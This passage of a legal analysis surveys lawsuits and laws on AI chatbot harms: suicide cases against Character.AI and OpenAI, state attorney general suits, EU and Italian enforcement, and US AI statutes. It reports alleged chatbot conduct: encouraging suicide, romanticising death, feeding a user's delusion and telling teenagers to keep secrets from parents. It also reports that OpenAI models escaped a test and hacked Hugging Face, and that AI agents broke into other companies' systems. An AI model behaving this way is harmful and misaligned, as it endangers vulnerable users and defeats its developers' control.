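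The companies also relied on the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In 1988 a California court used it to dismiss a suit against the singer Ozzy Osbourne by the parents of a young man who killed himself after listening to Osbourne's records. Conway accepted that Character Technologies could defend its users' right to receive speech. But she was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, because the companies had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech.

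*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, an account of the case by the free speech organisation FIRE, calls the judge's treatment of the issue cursory and notes that a defendant has no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, predicts that the decision will bring more lawsuits but warns that early wins might give plaintiffs false hope about the outcome.

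Garcia's case ended without a trial. In January 2026 she and families in Colorado, New York and Texas agreed to settle with Character Technologies and Google on undisclosed terms. Conway's ruling in Garcia's case does not bind other judges.

### What the Raines have to prove

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. He had first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and later talked to it about killing himself. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a San Francisco state court that August. They made seven claims, two of them for negligence.

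| Claim | What the Raines have to prove |
|---|---|
| Strict liability, defective design | ChatGPT is a product, its design was unsafe, and the design was a substantial cause of Adam's death |
| Strict liability, failure to warn | OpenAI knew or could have known of a danger that ordinary users would not recognise, and the lack of a warning contributed to his death |
| Negligence, in the design and in the warnings | OpenAI owed Adam a duty of care and was careless, and this contributed to his death |
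| Unfair Competition Law | OpenAI's conduct was an unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice, and it cost the family money or property |
| Wrongful death | One of the tort claims succeeds, so the parents can recover for their own loss |
| Survival action | Adam could have brought a claim himself if he had lived |

A single feature can support several of these claims. Suppose a chatbot remembers a lonely teenager's confidences and brings them up to keep him talking. His family could claim that the feature is a design defect. If the company knew that such features made some teenagers dependent and did not tell their parents, the family could add a claim for failure to warn. A negligence claim would focus on the company's conduct, such as whether it cut testing short to release the model sooner.

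Families want courts to call ChatGPT a product because California law makes a design claim easier to prove than carelessness. A design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. Once a family shows that the design contributed to the injury, the company must prove that the benefits outweighed the risks. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). If a judge agrees, the strict liability claims will fail, but the Raines can still argue that OpenAI was careless.

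European families will soon find it easier to bring such claims. The EU directive that counts software as a product also covers medically recognised damage to psychological health. If a case is so technical that proving the cause would be excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that the defect probably caused the harm. The court must then presume that it did unless the company proves otherwise.

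### Thirty-three cases in one court

The Raines were the first family to sue in the Californian cases against OpenAI, but other people's lawsuits have slowed theirs down. In November 2025 seven other claimants asked for one judge to handle eight cases against OpenAI, including the Raines'. OpenAI supported the request, while the Raines and First County Bank, which represents the estate of a murdered woman, opposed it. In San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request on 3 February and added four newer cases. He paused all twelve until a coordinating judge could take over.

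Coordination saves each family from paying to question the same witnesses about the same model, but it means that the Raines no longer control the pace of their own case. The cases differ a good deal. Five of the eight in the original request concerned deaths, of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Four of these families also argued that ChatGPT had broken California's law against deliberately helping someone to kill themselves. A civil court may presume that a company was negligent if its breach of a criminal law caused the kind of harm that the law exists to prevent.

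By 1 December 2026 Judge Ethan Schulman had 33 cases. In one of them, Charbel Habib, a civil engineer in Lebanon, is suing over the death in April of his 15-year-old son, Mathias. According to the San Francisco Focal, Habib alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor and romanticised death. His lawyers brought the case in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters.

Two estates are suing in different courts over the same murder-suicide. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had supported his delusion that she was spying on him. First County Bank sued for Adams's estate in state court. About three weeks later, the representative of Soelberg's estate sued OpenAI in federal court through a different law firm, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked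 murder-suicide*. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause the federal case because the state case would not resolve every claim (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). Both estates rely on tort law, so the choice of complainant changed the forum but not the body of law. It probably also changed the defence, since OpenAI can blame Soelberg for his own acts but cannot blame his mother.

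### The cause of a suicide

To decide causation, a court asks whether the chatbot in fact contributed substantially to the death, and whether the person's own decision to die legally breaks the link between the company's wrong and the death. Courts traditionally held that suicide broke the link, except where the defendant had custody of the person, as in a hospital or prison, or had caused a mental illness that the person could not resist. In 1988 California's highest court refused to hold a church liable for the suicide of a young man whom its pastors had counselled, because the pastors had no legal duty to prevent it.

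A chatbot company has no custody of its users, so families argue instead that the company designed a system to win a vulnerable person's trust, and that suicide was a foreseeable result of the design. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal post, predicts that the negligence and wrongful death claims will depend on causation and the facts of each case.

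The Raines and OpenAI draw opposite conclusions from the same conversations. The Raines say that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times and that OpenAI's monitoring flagged hundreds of Adam's messages, but nobody stepped in. OpenAI answered in November 2025 that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times. It added that he had thought about suicide long before he used ChatGPT, had bypassed its safeguards and had broken its terms of use. A jury could believe all of these claims and still have to decide whether Adam would have lived if ChatGPT had ended the conversations or alerted his parents.

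Figures for all users cannot show whether a chatbot caused a particular death. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users, or about 1.2 million of some 800 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The estimate helps families show that OpenAI could foresee the danger. But it also means that many people who talk to ChatGPT were already at risk, so some would have died whatever it told them. A family that knows only such totals is like the customers in Wilf-Townsend's brokerage example, who cannot tell which of them the chatbot harmed. The family's advantage is the transcript, which may show that the chatbot discouraged a child from telling his mother, or that it encouraged him to tell her.

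Conway's reasoning in *Garcia* does not solve the problem either, since nearly every harmful conversation depends on someone having built the app. At a trial, Garcia would have had to show that a particular defect contributed to the harm, for example that an age check would have kept out a determined 14-year-old.

By early December 2026, no jury had found that a chatbot caused a death, and no appeal court had decided whether a chatbot is a product or whether the First Amendment protects what it writes. It is also unsettled whether chatbot companies can use Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. OpenAI has raised it as a defense against the Raines' claims, though ChatGPT's replies come from OpenAI's own model.

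### Eight attorneys general

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found long identical passages in the complaints, because the states have the same lawyers. The states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were not. They describe deaths and delusions like some of those in the families' cases, but use them as evidence that OpenAI's statements were false.

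Most of the complaints about children fall into two groups. In the first, the states accuse OpenAI of reassuring parents, for example with an age rating of 12+ or 13+, while exposing teenagers to conversations that encouraged suicide or violence. Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that Arizona also says ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents or friends about it. In the second group, the states say that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent and did too little to find out which users were children. Montana brought such a claim under its privacy law.

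The complaints about medical advice also concern adults. The states argue that OpenAI described ChatGPT as trustworthy and reliable although it gave dangerous health advice and bad tax advice. In a private lawsuit from the same month, the parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy say that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. The parents have to connect that schedule to her death, while an attorney general could use it simply as an example of unreliable advice.

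Deception is easier to prove than the cause of a death, partly because of how the statutes are written. Those of Arizona and Iowa apply whether or not anyone has "in fact been misled, deceived, or damaged". The state can compare what OpenAI told the public with what the company's own tests and staff had found, and that comparison does not depend on any user's mental health. The same company documents can be used as evidence for every resident. OpenAI will also find it hard to use the argument that defeated Vermont's case against Clearview, because OpenAI has users in all eight states.

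The states still have much to prove. A general promise to take safety seriously may be too vague to mislead anyone, and ChatGPT tells users that it can make mistakes. A statement about testing is easier to challenge because a court can check it against the records. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the states accuse OpenAI of misleading people about how thoroughly it tested ChatGPT. The states also complain about AI agents that broke into other companies' systems, and Iowa has a separate count about testing such agents.

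Under consumer protection statutes like these, an attorney general can seek penalties, an order to change the product, and money for consumers. Iowa's statute allows penalties of up to $40,000 per violation. If a court counted 1,000 teenagers' accounts as 1,000 violations, the limit would be $40 million. Refunds would be small because most people use ChatGPT for free.

OpenAI replied that it already protects children and wants rules that apply to the whole industry. It says that users must be at least 13 and need a parent's permission if they are under 18, and that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. That average gives little information about the few who talk to it for hours. The company introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued. It has also added reminders to take a break during long sessions. In August 2026 it released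 a version for teenagers with stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations. Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, said in October that some of these protections do not work as intended. Fortune notes that the states' allegations may all date from before the August release. That timing matters more for an order to change ChatGPT than for penalties, which punish past conduct.

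The states chose a method that had just worked against Meta, which agreed in August to an $18 billion settlement and new child safety measures, ending a trial over teenagers' use of social media. Florida had sued OpenAI in June. According to KSBY's *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026), California followed in November and added a claim of public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right common to the public. No judge can combine cases in different states' courts as Murphy combined the families' cases in California, so the courts may reach different conclusions about the same statements.

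### Italy's data protection authority

In February 2023, a year before Sewell Setzer died, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the Californian company behind the companion app Replika, to stop using Italian users' data. Media reports and tests had shown that Replika gave unsuitable replies to children. The authority objected that the app had no age check, and that Luka could not rely on a contract to justify using children's data because children cannot validly make one. In April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million for having no valid ground for using the data, an inadequate privacy notice and no effective age check. It also opened an investigation into how the company had trained its model.

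The authority treated ChatGPT similarly. In March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop using Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked the service in Italy. OpenAI restored access about four weeks later, after adding an age question, a fuller privacy notice and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. In December 2024 the authority announced a €15 million fine and ordered OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI appealed, saying the fine was disproportionate and nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period concerned. A Rome court suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later.

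These cases suggest that a data protection authority can stop a service quickly but is much less certain to have a fine upheld. Neither order depended on a child having been injured, whereas an American family can usually sue only after the harm has happened. But the GDPR gives the authority power over personal data, not over what a chatbot tells a suicidal person. Luka could in principle have met the objections with a sound age check and a better privacy notice, which would have done little for an adult who became dependent on Replika. The Irish authority would probably lead any new case against OpenAI, because the company set up its European base in Dublin in 2024.

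An Italian parent who claimed compensation could use the missing age check to prove a breach of the GDPR, but would still have to connect the breach to the death.

### Character.AI in bankruptcy

Character Technologies announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, nine months after agreeing to settle with Garcia. A bankruptcy court gathers the company's assets into an estate and divides them among its creditors, without first deciding whether a chatbot was defective.

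American bankruptcy law automatically pauses most lawsuits against a bankrupt chatbot company, including those brought by injured users, but usually not lawsuits against other defendants, such as Google. The user, or a dead user's family, must file a claim against the bankruptcy estate by a deadline. If the parties cannot agree on the value of a claim for injury or death, a federal trial court decides it, so the user or family may still have to prove that the chatbot caused the harm. A settlement that the company signed but did not pay also becomes a claim against the estate.

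The family must then wait its turn among the company's creditors. Lenders with security over the company's property are paid first, up to the value of that property, and the costs of the bankruptcy are paid before ordinary creditors. Suppose a sale raises $32 million, lenders and lawyers take $12 million, and ordinary claims total $200 million. Each ordinary creditor gets ten cents in the dollar, so a family with a valid claim for $5 million gets $500,000. In a liquidation, a state's claim for penalties normally ranks behind the families' claims, so the state would get nothing in this example.

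The deadline for claiming is a particular problem for chatbot harms, because people may be slow to recognise them. Parents who first read their daughter's conversations with a chatbot a year after she was harmed may be too late to claim.

Attorneys general have more freedom than private claimants in a bankruptcy. The automatic pause does not stop a government from enforcing laws on health, safety or consumer protection, so Pennsylvania can continue to seek an order against unlicensed medical practice. The state cannot, however, collect money outside the bankruptcy.

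Two days after the announcement, 40 attorneys general filed a notice with the bankruptcy court that focused on the private chats Character.AI holds, including those about users' mental health and relationships. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) explains that the company's restrictions on what children could do on the app were voluntary, so a buyer could remove them. The attorneys general asked for protections in any sale. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026) adds allegations that the chatbots encouraged children to use illegal drugs and to hide content from their parents.

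A buyer at a bankruptcy sale can usually take a company's property free of old claims against it. The families must therefore seek compensation from the sale proceeds, and normally cannot pursue the app's new owner for what happened before. If a sale of personal data would break the company's privacy promises to its users, the court must appoint an independent official, called a consumer privacy ombudsman, and consider objections before approving the sale. In November, 42 attorneys general objected to the sale of users' chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026).

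In early December a bidder won the platform at auction for more than $32 million, but the sale still needs the court's approval. In announcing the auction, Character.AI said that user data would go to the buyer, except the accounts and data of people under 18. The attorneys general may count this as at least a partial success, though the buyer is still paying for adults' conversations. Somebody also has to keep the children's records safe, because families with claims on the estate may need them as evidence.

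Bankruptcy has treated injury and privacy harms very differently. An injury claim becomes a share of whatever money is left. A single user's privacy claim would too, but attorneys general can make protecting the privacy of millions of users a condition of the sale, which costs the estate money only if it lowers the price.

### British Columbia

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia, and then died by suicide. OpenAI had closed the attacker's ChatGPT account the previous June because of violent messages. Its staff had considered telling the police but decided that the messages did not point to an imminent attack. In September the province sued OpenAI in California, saying that one phone call to the police could have prevented the shooting (Owen 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*).

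A shooting can cause a government losses that no family could claim for, such as the cost of treating the wounded or replacing a damaged school. British Columbia passed special statutes to recover health care costs from tobacco and opioid companies, but it has none for chatbots. California law generally does not let a public body recover the ordinary cost of its emergency services unless a statute allows it.

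The province would also have difficulty suing for its people's losses. An American state can sometimes sue on behalf of its residents as a whole, but in 2000 a federal appeal court refused to let Mexico do this for Mexican workers on an egg farm in Maine. Families can sue for their own dead and injured. The province may be better placed to claim for the community's collective losses, if a court will accept that claim from a foreign government.

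The lawsuit may also produce evidence. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said that OpenAI had refused to share the attacker's conversations (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). A party to an American lawsuit can ask the judge to order the other side to hand over relevant documents, including staff messages about whether to call the police.

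After a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that it had encouraged the attacker through ChatGPT. OpenAI argued that it had no duty to warn. It said it could not have known what he planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI will find it harder to say this about Tumbler Ridge, where staff had looked at the account. California's highest court ruled in 1976 that a therapist who learns that a patient may attack someone must take reasonable steps to protect the likely victim. No court has decided whether a chatbot company owes a similar duty after banning a user for violent messages, or whether that duty would cover victims the messages did not identify.

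## Who enforces the new AI laws

So far, complainants have mostly had to fit AI into older laws. Legislators writing a new AI law can choose who may sue. In autumn 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two AI laws within two weeks that made different choices. Under SB 53, which covers the most powerful AI models, only the attorney general can sue for penalties. Under SB 243, which covers companion chatbots, anyone injured by a violation can sue.

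Only an attorney general can enforce the first four laws in the table, except that employees can bring their own claims under SB 53. Individuals can sue under the last two.

| Law | Who can sue | What they can get | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, powerful models | Attorney general, and employees punished for reporting dangers | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
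| New York RAISE Act, powerful models | Attorney general | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act | Attorney general | $10,000 to $12,000 per violation the company could have put right, $80,000 to $200,000 for others | In force since January 2026 |
| Colorado SB 26-189, automated decisions | Attorney general | Up to $20,000 per violation | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
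| California SB 243, companion chatbots | Injured people | $1,000 per violation or their actual loss if higher, an order to stop, legal fees | In force since January 2026 |
| Illinois hiring amendment | Applicants and employees, after a complaint to a state agency | Lost pay, damages, a job, legal fees | In force since January 2026 |

### Powerful models and incident reports

SB 53 covers companies that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be of a listed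 kind, such as an unsupervised cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

Companies must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can report incidents too, but the office has to review only the companies' reports. The state's public records law doesn't apply to any of these reports, so outsiders will learn little from them. From 2027 the office must give legislators an anonymised summary each year.

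SB 53, California's AI safety law, defines an incident narrowly. Someone must die or be injured, a catastrophic risk must materialize, or a model must deceive its own developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Amendments limited some categories to incidents that cause harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. In 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. SB 53 did not cover the hack, and Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, called this a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

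A large company also breaks SB 53 if it fails to follow its own framework. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. The group could perhaps sue under California's Unfair Competition Law and claim its staff time as a loss, but a court would have to accept that SB 53 does not rule out such a suit.

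Employees whose job is to manage the risk of critical safety incidents are in a better position. A company may not punish them for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or a manager about a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, they win unless the company proves by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticised late amendments that narrowed who qualifies. An engineer on another team who found the same danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

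Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that companies hold much of the expertise, so SB 53 lets them design their own safety practices and gives public bodies the power to check their claims. The state wants evidence for future policy, which gives it little reason to involve injured people. New York's RAISE Act has a similar design but allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to AI Law Tracker, a compliance website. Illinois has since passed its own law on powerful models, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws.

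### One applicant in three states

Suppose an employer uses the same hiring software in Chicago, Dallas and Denver. The software rejects women more often than men, though nobody intended it to. A woman applies in all three cities, and the software rejects her each time.

A job applicant in Chicago can use the 2024 amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act. It prohibits employers from using AI in hiring if the effect is to discriminate against a protected group, and requires employers to tell applicants that they use it. She first complains to the state's Department of Human Rights and can later take the case to court herself. Illinois's attorney general can also sue over a pattern of discrimination.

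In Dallas she has no claim under the Texas act, which applies to companies only if they intended to discriminate. She could use the attorney general's online complaint form, but the attorney general would also need evidence of intent and would have to give the employer 60 days to fix the problem before suing. She still has her older rights under federal and Texas discrimination law.

In Denver, the law will change on 1 January 2027. Colorado's original AI act, passed in 2024, required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Legislators replaced it in May 2026 with a law that drops this duty, as ArentFox Schiff explains in *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Under the new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, the employer must tell the applicant that it uses the software, and explain the software's role within 30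 days of rejecting her. She can ask for the data it used, correct factual mistakes and have a person reconsider the decision, as far as this is commercially reasonable. But she cannot make the employer correct the score itself.

If the employer ignores her, only the attorney general can act. Until 2030, he must usually give the employer 60 days to comply before acting, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. A breach also counts as a deceptive trade practice, which would normally let consumers sue, so legislators gave the attorney general sole power to enforce these duties. Consumers therefore can't use the indirect route they might try in New York.

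The Colorado law may still help her in a lawsuit. She learns from the explanation that software influenced the decision, and the employer must keep relevant records for at least three years. She can use both in a claim under the state's older discrimination statute, and a court will divide the blame between the employer and the software's developer. Neither can use their contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other.

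### A price for each missed reminder

SB 243 requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. If a company knows that a user is a child, it must by default remind them every three hours that they are talking to software and should take a break. AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025) reproduces the clause that gives a right to sue to anyone who suffers "injury in fact" from a breach. A Californian teenager suing under SB 243 would therefore probably need an injury beyond the breach itself, which Illinois claimants under BIPA do not.

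The clause does not specify how to count violations. Suppose 1,000 teenagers prove they were injured, and each went without 50 required reminders. The minimum damages are $50 million if a court counts each missed reminder and $1 million if it counts one violation per teenager. Illinois had the same uncertainty until the White Castle ruling and the amendment that followed. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* noted in 2025 that the law had drawn attention because it could lead to significant damages claims.

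Under the new claim, a family like the Raines does not have to argue over whether a chatbot is a product, but they must still prove that the breach caused the harm. Cases about money might be easier, such as one brought by a lonely user who paid for months of subscription because the company had not disclosed that the companion was software.

### Should individuals be able to sue?

Supporters of enforcement by officials alone say it makes the law more consistent. One office decides what a vague phrase means and can publish its view in advance. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, has been writing rules on when software "materially influences" a decision. With private lawsuits, companies may have to wait for judges to interpret the law, and judges can disagree, as they have over whether older job applicants can bring disparate impact claims.

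But consistent enforcement depends on who holds the office. Weiser's department has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) replied for the US Chamber of Commerce that such a statement does not bind future decisions. The law takes effect on 1 January, and Weiser's second and last term ends the same month.

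The worry about opportunistic lawsuits has better evidence, although Illinois showed after the White Castle case that legislators can limit damages and still let individuals sue. A lawyer who earns a share of the damages has a strong financial incentive to sue over a technical mistake that an official could excuse once the company fixes it. Lawsuits also add to the cost of compliance, and Crenshaw says Colorado has not estimated that cost for its rules.

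Examples from Texas and New York City also support Solove and Citron's point that regulators cannot pursue every violation. Texas passed its biometric law in 2009, but its attorney general did not sue under it until the Meta case in 2022. By then, private claimants had filed hundreds of lawsuits under Illinois's similar 2008 law. New York City has required bias audits of some hiring software since 2023. In December 2025, the state comptroller reported that the city department enforcing the rule had received two complaints in two years and had found one problem among the 32 companies it checked. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible problems at the same companies.

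Private claimants can get compensation, while penalties usually go to the state. They can also still sue when a new government changes its enforcement priorities. For example, job applicants whose disparate impact complaints the EEOC closed could still go to court, which they could not have done under a statute that only the agency could enforce.

Companies can also stop an official from enforcing a law more easily than they can stop thousands of potential claimants, because they can sue the attorney general before the law takes effect and ask a judge to suspend it. In 2021 the Supreme Court rejected most of the clinics' early challenge to a Texas abortion law that private people enforced through lawsuits, because the clinics could identify hardly any officials responsible for enforcing it.

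The case for leaving enforcement to officials seems strongest for laws like SB 53. A company that skips a risk assessment has usually not injured anybody yet, so private claimants would struggle to show standing or a loss. But only the attorney general can then respond when a company breaks the law, and the legislature could at least let outsiders demand an answer to a complaint. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell 2025) describes how SB 53 lost its liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied, so its design reflects lobbying as well as principle.

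When hiring software or chatbots cause harm, the victims are identifiable people, and the evidence from Texas and New York City suggests that officials will miss much of that harm. Illinois's hiring amendment is a reasonable compromise. Applicants must first go to an agency, which can settle or dismiss weak complaints but cannot keep applicants out of court indefinitely.

### The federal attempt to displace state law

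On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against what he described as a patchwork of fifty regulatory regimes. It told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws and the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. The Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), a memo of 9 January, set up a team to bring these challenges. CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* reported that politicians of both parties had opposed the order.

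A president cannot cancel a state law by order. Pre-emption, the displacement of state law by federal law, normally requires a statute from Congress or a regulation under one. The task force can argue in court that a state law conflicts with existing federal regulations, but few federal regulations cover AI. It can also argue that the law unconstitutionally regulates trade between states. The Supreme Court weakened that argument in 2023, when it upheld California's rules on pork, which mostly affected farms in other states.

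The team's first case concerned Colorado's 2024 act. The AI company xAI sued Weiser in April 2026, making six constitutional claims, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. The Justice Department joined the lawsuit two weeks later, objecting that the act treated people unequally by race and sex because it exempted software designed to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination. Weiser, xAI and the department then agreed to suspend enforcement, and a judge approved the agreement on 27 April. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* reports that it also protected companies from penalties for breaches up to two weeks after a decision on an injunction.

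Colorado replaced the act before any judge ruled on it, so the department helped stop a state law without winning in court, though legislators already had doubts about the act. The lawsuit was still pending in October (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). If private claimants had been able to enforce the act, Weiser's agreement would not have bound them.

xAI did worse in Minnesota, which had banned AI tools that make realistic nude pictures out of photographs of clothed people. The penalty is $500,000 per violation. The company sued in July 2026, days before the ban took effect, and argued that it restricted free speech. The Justice Department supported xAI, as Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. On 4 September the judge refused to suspend the ban because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not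 shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, he did not discuss whether the company was likely to win, and xAI has appealed.

Congress could displace state law much more effectively. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In June 2026 two House members, one from each party, published a draft that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also bar state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group thought the draft too weak, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft from September would regulate companies more strictly and displace more state law.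 It would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Neither draft had become law by early December.

What each complainant would lose depends on the wording of the ban.

| Complainant | Ban on state laws about developing models | Ban on all state laws written for AI |
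|---|---|---|
| Attorney general | Loses SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Also loses the Texas and Colorado acts, keeps consumer law |
| Employee of an AI company | Loses the protection in SB 53, keeps general whistleblower law | The same |
| Chatbot user | Probably keeps SB 243 | Loses SB 243, keeps tort and consumer claims |
| Rejected applicant | Keeps current rights | Loses Illinois's amendment and Colorado's explanations, keeps older discrimination law |
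| Family of someone who died | Probably keeps tort claims | Keeps tort claims unless the ban extends to them |

The chatbot user's position is uncertain because a court might treat a rule about a chatbot's safeguards as a rule about developing the model. However, the executive order says the administration's proposal for Congress should leave state child safety laws in place. SB 53 allows for a federal replacement by letting a company meet its reporting duty through an equivalent federal standard that the Office of Emergency Services has approved.

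Depending on its wording, a federal AI law could prevent families from bringing state tort claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a man injured when a catheter burst in his artery could not sue the manufacturer under state tort law. Federal regulators had approved the device, and the federal statute barred states from adding their own requirements, which the Court read to include tort damages. If Congress let a federal agency approve AI models and similarly barred state "requirements", OpenAI could make the same argument against the Raines.

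### Complaining under the EU's AI Act

Article 85 of the AI Act lets any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks whether products comply with the law. Complainants do not have to show that the breach affected them, so a campaign group can complain in its own name. But the authority only has to take the complaint into account, and the AI Act has no equivalent of the GDPR's right to take an inactive authority to court.

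Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a company uses a high-risk AI system, such as hiring software, to make a decision that significantly affects them. The main duties on such systems were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone many of them until December 2027.

The AI Act gives nobody a claim for damages. A person who suffers loss has to use the GDPR, discrimination law or national tort law. However, approved organisations can enforce the act under the Representative Actions Directive. A consumer association could therefore ask a court to stop a breach that an authority had ignored.

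The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Since 2 August 2025, their developers have had duties on documentation and copyright, and on safety for the most powerful models. The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, though developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. It can demand documents, test a model, and order the developer to reduce the model's risks or withdraw it. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

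Companies that build products on a general-purpose model can complain to the AI Office about its developer, and a panel of independent scientists can warn the office about dangerous models. An ordinary user has no such formal right and has to hope that a national authority passes the matter on.

### Two liability directives, one of them withdrawn

In September 2022 the Commission proposed two directives to help people get compensation. EU lawmakers adopted one of them, the new Product Liability Directive, in 2024. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and covers injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. If a claimant presents a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective.

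The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. This could give people an indirect way to use the AI Act. Suppose an authority finds that a medical chatbot lacked the human oversight the act requires, and a patient was hurt because nobody checked its advice. The patient could use that breach to show that the chatbot was defective, even without a right to sue under the act.

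A product already on sale stays under the 1985 rules, which do not clearly cover software. If the company later modifies it substantially, the modified version counts as a new product. The parties in a case about a frequently updated chatbot may therefore argue over which update made it a new product.

The Commission's other proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who had to prove fault. If a claimant showed that a company had broken a relevant duty and that this had probably influenced the AI system's output, the court would have presumed that the fault caused the output. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so that October.

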